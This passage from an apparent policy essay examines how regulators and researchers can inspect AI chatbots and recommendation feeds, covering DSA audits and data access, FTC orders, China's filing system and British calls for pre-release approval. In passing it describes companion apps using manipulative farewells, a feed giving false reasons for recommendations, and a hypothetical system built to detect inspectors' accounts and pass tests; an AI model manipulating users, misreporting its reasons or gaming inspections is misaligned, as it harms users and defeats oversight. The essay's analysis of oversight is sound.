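| Outputs that differ for each user | Logs, and statistics for different groups | Individual feeds, unless users agree to share them |
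| Silent updates | A dated record of changes and copies of old versions | How an old feed would have reacted to today's videos |
| Private conversations | Anonymous totals, and a way for users to share their own chats | Most individual conversations |

A law can therefore remove most trade secrecy and make updates visible, but it cannot make a model explainable when no one knows how to explain it. A law can also reduce the opacity that comes from personalisation and private conversations, though removing that opacity completely would expose users' private information.

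### Ways of examining a service

Researchers who use test accounts write a program that imitates a user. It opens an account, enters an age and location, watches or searches according to a script, and records what the service shows. They then compare accounts that differ in only one respect. De Freitas and colleagues did much the same when they had GPT-4o say goodbye to companion apps. Because researchers control everything the account does, they can identify what triggers a response. They cannot tell how many real people have the same experience or whether it harms them.

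In data donation, volunteers install a browser extension that records their feed, or download their own data from the company, and pass it to researchers, who remove names and look for patterns. This shows what real users saw, including things that scripted tests would miss. But volunteers may not be typical users, and someone with an embarrassing chat history is less likely to share it. Browser extensions also miss most of what happens inside phone apps, where people watch most short videos.

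Auditors usually rely on policies, test results and staff interviews, and check whether these agree. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces these techniques to financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow. Documents can reveal what managers knew and when, which test accounts cannot, but they are weaker evidence of what a feed is showing people this week.

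With direct access, an examiner can query the system repeatedly, read its code and ranking weights, and search its logs. An investigator could then rerun the order for dishwasher tablets without the shop's earnings in the calculation. Logs can also show how often something happened across all users. Code alone reveals less than people often expect, because a feed's behaviour also depends on the data passing through it.

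None of these methods reliably shows how a design changes people. The company has to test that with a randomised experiment on its own users, who are numerous enough for it to detect very small effects. But the experiment can test only versions the company is willing to build, and outsiders have to trust that the company ran it as described. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and co-authors reported that Meta had temporarily changed its normal news feed during the 2020 election experiments, which complicates the comparison with the chronological feed.

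### How many test accounts an inspector needs

Suppose an inspector suspects that a video feed shows more videos about extreme dieting to girls than to boys. She sets up two groups of accounts, all aged 15, that follow the same script and differ only in the sex she entered. Each account watches 200 videos. She doesn't know that these videos actually make up an average of 6% of the feed for girls and 5% for boys.

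Accounts within each group also differ from one another, because every feed develops in its own direction after the first few videos. Assume that these shares have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A common rule of thumb for the number of accounts in each group is:

*n* ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the difference she wants to detect. With *n* accounts in each group, she has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d*, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a difference of one point, she needs 16 × (4 ÷ 1)² = 256 accounts in each group.

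| True difference | Accounts in each group | Accounts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 16 | 32 |
| 2 percentage points | 64 | 128 |
| 1 percentage point | 256 | 512 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 1,024 | 2,048 |

Halving the difference an auditor wants to detect quadruples the number of accounts she needs. Having each account watch more videos helps little. With 2,000 videos per account instead of 200, she would still need about 220 accounts in each group, because most of the variation is between accounts.

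At 20 seconds a video, 512 accounts would watch for a total of about 570 hours. A program can run many accounts at once, but a platform that notices hundreds of similar new accounts may delete them. The inspector should run both groups at the same time, so that an update during the test affects both equally.

The company has millions of real users, so it could find a one-point difference in its own logs much more easily. But real girls and boys choose different videos, so no one could tell from the logs alone whether the feed was responding to their sex or to their behaviour. Ideally, the inspector would have both kinds of evidence.

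### Audits under Article 37

Under Article 37 of the DSA, very large platforms and search engines pay for their own yearly audits. The auditor judges whether the company met each obligation and gives an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative. The company must then explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

Three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, conducted 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Many of these auditors already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press. Two smaller firms conducted the other audits: FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

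The overall audit results look more severe than the results for individual obligations, because a service can get a negative overall opinion for failing just one. Compact (2026) reports that Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, and that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second. For individual obligations, KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, found that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

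Those percentages are hard to interpret, because a positive opinion may only mean that the paperwork is in order. Albert found that, for the systemic-risk duty, auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented a process and linked each risk to some measure. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not decide whether a particular feature should have had one.

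Auditors also interpret the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked eight platforms' tools for influencers to declare advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors disagreed about what the duty meant and some checked far more thoroughly than others. Solarova and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that the auditors examined AI systems in little technical depth. They recommend adding tests with simulated users. These tests would be clearly better at showing, for example, whether a feed targets minors with advertising, but they would not reveal what the company's managers knew.

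The other common criticism concerns auditors' independence. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, warns of "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the interests of the companies that pay them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, a 2024 paper, describes two safeguards in the rules. Fees may not depend on the result, and auditors may not also sell certain related services to the company. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

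A company can escape a critical auditor, as X did. FTI gave X negative conclusions on its handling of systemic risks, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed an industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round, auditors had withheld opinions on the same duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

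The guidance has some logic, but it removes the auditor's opinion where doubts about compliance are greatest. Some other audit systems require a change of auditor, so a change is not suspicious in itself, but X's freedom to choose the replacement is a problem.

Auditors still issue critical findings. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the auditor FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. An auditor can reject such an argument, but only the European Commission can make the company change.

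An authority could instead select the auditor and charge the company for the work. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that how auditors are selected, what information they can access and whether the results are published all affect whether audits work. Public examiners can overlook problems too. Raji and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST did not measure racial differences in its regular face recognition tests until outside researchers had exposed them. Even with a public auditor, outsiders would therefore still need to be able to examine the same systems.

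### Researchers' requests under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data for studying systemic risks. They can ask a very large service directly for data that is already publicly accessible, such as public posts and view counts. For internal data, they have to go through a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator:

1. The researchers specify the data and the risk they want to study, and show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest and can protect the data.
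2. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, decides whether to approve them.
3. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it lacks the data, or if disclosure would seriously threaten security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
5. The company provides access under the agreed safeguards.

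The route to internal data opened in late October 2025. The European Commission had counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). At a September conference, the researcher Katrin Weller said that coordinators had not yet approved any applications (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don't succeed*. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, and applied on the day the portal opened. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator replied that they had failed five of seven conditions. It said they had not proved that they were eligible researchers, though both worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages.

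The applicants accept much of the blame because they treated the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that needed help from university lawyers and security staff. They also think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. Their case for careful checks is fair, but the procedure favours universities with large legal departments, and a study of an election may begin long after the vote.

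AlgorithmWatch was another early applicant. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only Google's AI summary. If people stop visiting news sites, publishers may be unable to pay for the reporting the summaries rely on. In the group's tests, several summaries wrongly named Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor. Outsiders can find such errors by searching, but they need Google's data to know how often people click through to websites.

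AlgorithmWatch sent the German coordinator its request for data access 20 months after the law was supposed to make such requests possible. AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, and Weller's account suggests that nobody had received approval by mid-September. Vermeulen and Lemoine, however, write as though the group already has access.

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, notes that researchers must specify the data they want without knowing what the platform collects. For example, a team unaware of TikTok's control group could hardly request its results. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller considers these superficial so far. The law does not define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to offer mainly anonymous totals and ready-made datasets, which are of little use to someone studying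 how a conversation develops.

Public data has also become harder to obtain. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In Britain, a taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The EU has enforced its rule by fining X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

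ChatGPT will come under both Article 37 and Article 40 when its new duties begin, but neither article covers companion apps, talking toys or smart speakers.

### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions for a study without proving that anyone broke the law. On 11 September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions.

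The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they approve characters, how they make money from engagement, and what they do with personal information from conversations. These questions cover facts that test accounts cannot reveal, such as whether staff measured the effect of a pleading farewell and decided to keep it. The orders also covered Character Technologies, whose app is much smaller than the services the DSA targets.

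The FTC's chatbot study still relies on the companies' own answers. The agency can punish a refusal to answer, but it does not test the chatbots itself as part of such a study, and it must protect trade secrets when it publishes. It does not appear to have published its findings. Its earlier study of social media and video services took from December 2020 to September 2024, and at that pace the chatbot study would appear around the middle of 2029.

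### Lawsuits against researchers

Researchers who cannot get permission to access data often collect it anyway. They may use a program to copy public posts, known as scraping, or open test accounts under invented names. Many platforms prohibit both in their terms of service.

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of scraping posts and of using another organisation's login to obtain data from a monitoring tool. X sought compensation for lost advertising, which it blamed on the reports and put at tens of millions of dollars. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its speech.

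X appealed and filed its *Plaintiff's Opening Brief* (Knight Institute copy) in July 2024. The Ninth Circuit heard the case in autumn 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned the claim for damages and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if the researchers win, they will have spent more than three years defending themselves, and a university department or a small charity might not be able to afford such a long legal defence.

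A company can also stop a project without going to court. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting privacy under a settlement with the FTC, but the FTC replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. That year, AlgorithmWatch also ended a data-donation study of Instagram after what it described as threats from Facebook.

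Companies have reasons to be careful about giving researchers access to data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data about millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed it to a political consultancy. A law that protected anyone who claimed to be doing research would invite similar abuse.

Most proposals therefore offer a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits for researchers who meet certain conditions. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill from 2021 that Congress has not passed, would have protected researchers and journalists who collected data in the public interest and took steps to safeguard privacy. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend the accounts they need for testing.

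Legislators would do better to put such promises into law, since a company could withdraw its own once the findings became inconvenient. The EU has partly done this. When the Commission fined X, it treated the company's contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers as part of the breach.

### Whether opaque systems can be regulated

A regulator can often set limits on what a system does even if its own makers don't understand how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and an inspector can crash-test a car without understanding its engine. The officials who investigated TikTok's recommendations did not need its exact algorithm.

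The objection is much stronger against rules that require an explanation. If a law requires a platform to tell users why it recommended each video, the platform can give a reason, but that reason may have little to do with how it ranked the video. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, even though those accounts had never posted a comment. The researchers could tell the explanation was false because they controlled the accounts, but most wrong explanations would be harder to catch.

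A rule on outcomes avoids this problem. It might allow no more than two in every hundred videos shown to a fifteen-year-old to promote extreme dieting, or limit an AI companion to one reply after a user says goodbye. An inspector can check both by counting. In the United States, free-speech law would make the dieting rule harder to defend.

Someone has to choose the number, and companies may then design their products to pass the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A company could similarly design its feed to pass when an account looked like an inspector's, so a regulator would need to compare the results from its test accounts with donated data or a random sample of logs from real users.

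Rare failures are even harder to detect through testing. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing therefore cannot replace a duty to record and report serious incidents. It also misses slow effects, such as a user's growing dependence on an AI companion.

People still need explanations to challenge individual decisions. If a woman's AI assistant orders the wrong dishwasher tablets, she can't learn from an average for all customers whether the shop's profit influenced the choice. In such cases, the law can require records of the factors the system used, even if nobody can explain every calculation inside the model.

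## Approval before release, and who would enforce it

Audits, test accounts and data requests mostly examine services that people already use. A government could instead demand evidence before release, as it does for medicines. People who call for this may mean any of four procedures, which give the authority very different amounts of power.

### Registration, certification, testing and licensing

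Registration means a provider describes its service to an authority, which records the description. In certification, an independent body confirms that the service meets a published standard. Testing before release means running the system through set tasks and comparing the results with a pass mark. Licensing makes it illegal to release the service without permission, which the authority can make conditional or withdraw. Governments can combine these procedures, for example by licensing only services that pass a test.

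Suppose a small company releases a companion app and, a week later, rewrites the system prompt to make the character more affectionate.

| Procedure | What the company submits | Who judges it | What happens after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A description of the app, its model and its known risks | Usually nobody, beyond checking that the form is complete | The company corrects the entry if the change affects it |
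| Certification | Documents, test results and access to staff | An accredited body, often private | The certificate normally stands unless the change is substantial |
| Testing | A working copy of the app | A public or private laboratory | The result describes an app that no longer exists |
| Licensing | Evidence that the app is safe enough for its purpose | A public authority | The company has to wait if the licence covers the prompt |

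The main practical difficulty is deciding which changes need a new application. If every change does, the company can't correct a spelling mistake without permission. If only a new model counts as a substantial change, the company could rewrite the existing model's instructions to make it more affectionate without review, although that may affect users more than a new model would.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A similar plan for the companion app might allow any change of tone, as long as the character still let users leave in 500 simulated goodbyes. Adding a long-term memory would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

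### China's filing systems

China has the largest working examples. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and cover short-video feeds, search rankings and shopping suggestions. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, providers must file an algorithm and carry out a security assessment if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations.

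China's algorithm filing is a form of registration, not approval before release. BestHub's *Understanding China’s Algorithm Filing Requirements* explains that a company has ten working days after starting the service to file. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners says the regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or refuse with reasons, and the company must report changes within ten working days. A feed could therefore run for weeks before an official looked at it, and an update could reach users before the regulator heard of it.

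The public part of a filing contains little. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) gives the example of the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network. According to the filing, the algorithm adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient", which an outsider could have guessed. Companies also give the regulator a list of their training datasets, a statement on their use of personal data and a security self-assessment, but the public sees none of these. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the regulator gets the code. They cite a report that ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to officials with "a mix of metaphors and simplified language".

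The fines are small for a large platform. The rules, as translated on Digital Policy Alert, set them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) for serious or uncorrected breaches, although the authorities can also suspend updates to the service.

The procedure for generative AI is stricter. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, which reproduces part of a *Wired* article, reports that developers must show how their products avoid 31 categories of risk, including psychological harm and "violating core socialist values". The local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China passes the application to the central office for final approval.

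China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document in 2024 that sets numerical pass marks. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model and check the answers by hand, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Still, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass, which is far too lenient for conversations about suicide.

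A state can register these services on a large scale, as China has. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that call an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The older algorithm registry is larger and uses a different counting method. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* found 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies there in April 2025.

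Chinese apps must display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use, so the user of a companion app can find out whose model is behind the character. Other countries could easily copy this rule. It is hard to tell whether the filings make anyone safer, because the regulator announces which services succeeded but not their test results or how many it refused. The procedure also lets the state block chatbots that discuss politics in ways it dislikes.

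### British calls for proof of safety

In Britain, pressure for approval has been strongest over toys. On 20 November 2026, campaigners delivered a letter from 52 MPs and peers asking the Business Secretary to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, explains that the letter, led by Baroness Finlay, relies on powers the minister already has. The letter followed tests by the parents' group Set@16, in which a plush bunny sold for children aged three and over answered innocent questions with talk of bondage. Amazon removed the bunny, but the campaigners say it was off sale for only about 48 hours.

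*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the group found at least 28 such toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. The makers may have run tests without publishing them, but according to the letter, they should have to show them. Even so, powers over toys would not cover the same character in an app.

Parliamentarians have proposed broader versions of the idea. In 2024, a Commons committee recommended "robust, independent testing and performance analysis prior to deployment", according to the law firm Wiggin. In March 2026, 31 organisations and individuals backed an amendment by Baroness Kidron that would have made it a crime to deploy an unsafe chatbot (MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026)). Companies would not have needed permission to release a chatbot, but they would have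 risked prosecution if it was unsafe. Ministers preferred a power to extend the existing duties on illegal content.

Two committee reports followed in the autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its 20 recommendations would require due diligence from both developers and the businesses that use their systems, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to halt a deployment. It is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, so a law that followed it closely might not cover a consumer product like the bunny.

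Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, already tests models before release, but it depends on companies' cooperation and can't forbid anything. In a Commons debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds called for compulsory vetting, complaining that the institute's work "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Her example also shows a limit of vetting, since an examiner checking whether a model helps with weapons may not test whether it will undress people in photographs.

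### The arguments over approval

Requiring approval before release could prevent harm, but its more important effect may be to shift the burden of proof to the company. Under the law on unfair practices or defects, an authority or a family has to prove that a service is harmful, and the service stays on sale in the meantime. An approval system would keep it off the market until the company provided adequate evidence of safety. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she refused to approve it because the company's evidence of safety was poor. As a result, the United States largely escaped the birth defects that the drug caused in thousands of children elsewhere.

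For a companion app, the provider would have to run the long comparison between users that authorities can't run themselves.

The usual objection to approval before release is delay, which can harm users as well as inconvenience them. Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion users gives dangerous medical advice to one in 50,000 of them each year, and a new version would halve that rate. If approval takes six months, about 6,000 more people will receive dangerous advice during that time. An authority could let companies release safety fixes immediately and report them afterwards, but companies would then have a reason to call every update a safety fix.

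Approval also favours large firms. If it costs $300,000, a service with 1.2 billion users pays a fraction of a cent per user, while an app with 10,000 users pays $30 per user. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee has examined the fear among supporters of open-source AI that testing requirements would "entrench big tech". Lower fees and simpler tests for small firms would help, but several of the companion apps that used manipulative farewells are small compared with ChatGPT.

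A more basic problem is that nobody has agreed on which tests to use. China's pass marks are based on whether single answers are acceptable, so they don't measure whether a lonely person becomes dependent over a year. Bean and colleagues' medical experiment showed that a model can do well when tested alone and still fail ordinary users, so a licence could give the public false confidence. This objection is strongest against licensing a general chatbot and weakest where the failure is easy to recognise, as when a toy discusses bondage with a toddler.

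Better tests would not remove the objection that approval gives the government control over speech. American courts are especially suspicious of requirements to get permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's procedure for licensing films. It held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and that a court must decide quickly. Approval's main advantage is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, and this rule would reverse that, at least where an authority judged what a chatbot says. Requirements about age checks, data security or the handling of recordings would be easier to defend.

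### Staff, money and reach

An approval system needs people who can assess the applications. China added 133 generative services to its national list in September and October 2026, or about 800 a year at that rate. If each took eight weeks of a specialist's time, and each specialist worked 46 weeks a year, the authority would need about 140 specialists. If each service then changed once a month and each change took one week to check, it would need about 210 more, so the updates would require more staff than the first approvals.

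Few authorities have anything like this number. An Ofcom director told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that the regulator had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning, who also work on its other duties (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as a 35% cut. The Information Commissioner's Office requires companies to consult it about some high-risk uses of data, but its witness said it has "no veto as such".

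In the United States, the FTC had about 1,300 staff and a budget of about $425 million in 2024 for both competition and consumer protection across most of the economy. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which would have to deal with talking toys, had a budget of about $150 million for products as varied as cots and lawnmowers. The European Commission planned for about 140 people when it set up its AI Office in 2024.

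Funding is the easier problem, because the companies can pay. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge very large services for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of worldwide annual net income. A company with €20 billion in net income would pay at most €10 million. Fees also partly fund medicines regulators, although this gives the regulators some incentive to keep applicants happy.

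Money doesn't produce standards, however, and a lack of standards has already delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce it. A government that made approval compulsory before tests existed would have to either block every service or approve services based on their paperwork.

Responsibilities also overlap. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators whose work involves AI, none dedicated to it. The plush bunny alone could involve the product-safety office, the Information Commissioner if it records children, the competition authority if its advertising misleads parents, and Ofcom if its chatbot searches the web. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum coordinates four regulators, but the product-safety office is not one of them.

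Many providers are also based abroad. *Guardrails for growth* notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Regulators can still reach foreign companies that want local customers. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the American maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop using Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. When a company has no local office or assets, regulators can often do more by acting against an importer, an online shop or an app store. None of these measures helps when someone downloads a model and runs a companion on a home computer, because there is no provider for a regulator to approve or stop.

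### Pre-emption in the United States

American states do much of the regulatory work that federal agencies lack the staff or powers to do. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts 16 state chatbot bills that became law that year. Congress could override, or "pre-empt", such laws.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept those laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the president still needed Congress or the courts.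 In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

Under the order, any proposed federal override should exempt child-safety laws. New York's ban on unsafe companion features for minors would probably survive on those terms. Rules that protect adults seem more likely to be overridden, including Washington's requirement that providers stop chatbots from claiming to be human.

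Companies reasonably complain that state rules are inconsistent. New York and California, for example, have different limits on what a chatbot may remember about a child, so a provider needs either two versions or one that satisfies both states. A single federal rule would solve this, but the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have removed the state rules without providing a federal one.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid companies to release the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. This comes close to licensing, but the bill defines those models by the computing power used in training, so it would apply to the model behind ChatGPT and not to a small companion app's character or a toy's instructions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are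 also about frontier models. Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, from October 2025, would regulate consumer services by banning AI companions for minors and requiring age checks. Neither Senate bill appears to have become law.

### A new regulator, stronger existing ones or private inspectors

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new body to cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that sells the final service (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). This would put scarce specialists in one place, give a parent who bought a faulty AI toy one office to call, and let investigators trace the fault from the toy to the model inside it. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator.

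Ofcom's witness replied that AI may be more like electricity, which different authorities regulate in factories, homes and hospitals. The regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator. They have a stake in the matter because a single regulator would take over some of their powers, but they are right that a specialist in language models may know little about toys or medicine. A new regulator would also take time to set up. Even though Ofcom already existed when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, the Act's main duties on protecting children did not come into force until July 2025.

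Giving existing authorities more powers is quicker. Parliament could let the product-safety office demand to see a toymaker's chatbot tests before the toy is sold, and let Ofcom suspend a chatbot that repeatedly fails a safety test. The equality commission's chair told the committee that ministers should first fund the existing regulators properly. This option works well for toys and recordings, which an authority already oversees, but badly for an adult's dependence on a companion app, which could remain outside every authority's main responsibilities however well the authorities cooperate.

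Accredited private firms could supply inspectors faster than a government could hire them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one. Competition would encourage the regulators to invent better tests, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve those outcomes.

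It would also encourage them to please their customers, as with audits under the Digital Services Act. For example, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that was secretly filling its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010 after their own inspection. Private inspection therefore still needs a public authority that assigns the inspectors, repeats some of their tests without warning and can order a product off the market.

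The amount of work depends heavily on which products a government starts with. If each test took one specialist eight weeks, testing the 28 chatbot toys that campaigners found in Britain would occupy about five specialists for a year. Makers sell these toys for a stated purpose and age group, and shops can refuse to stock any toy without a certificate.
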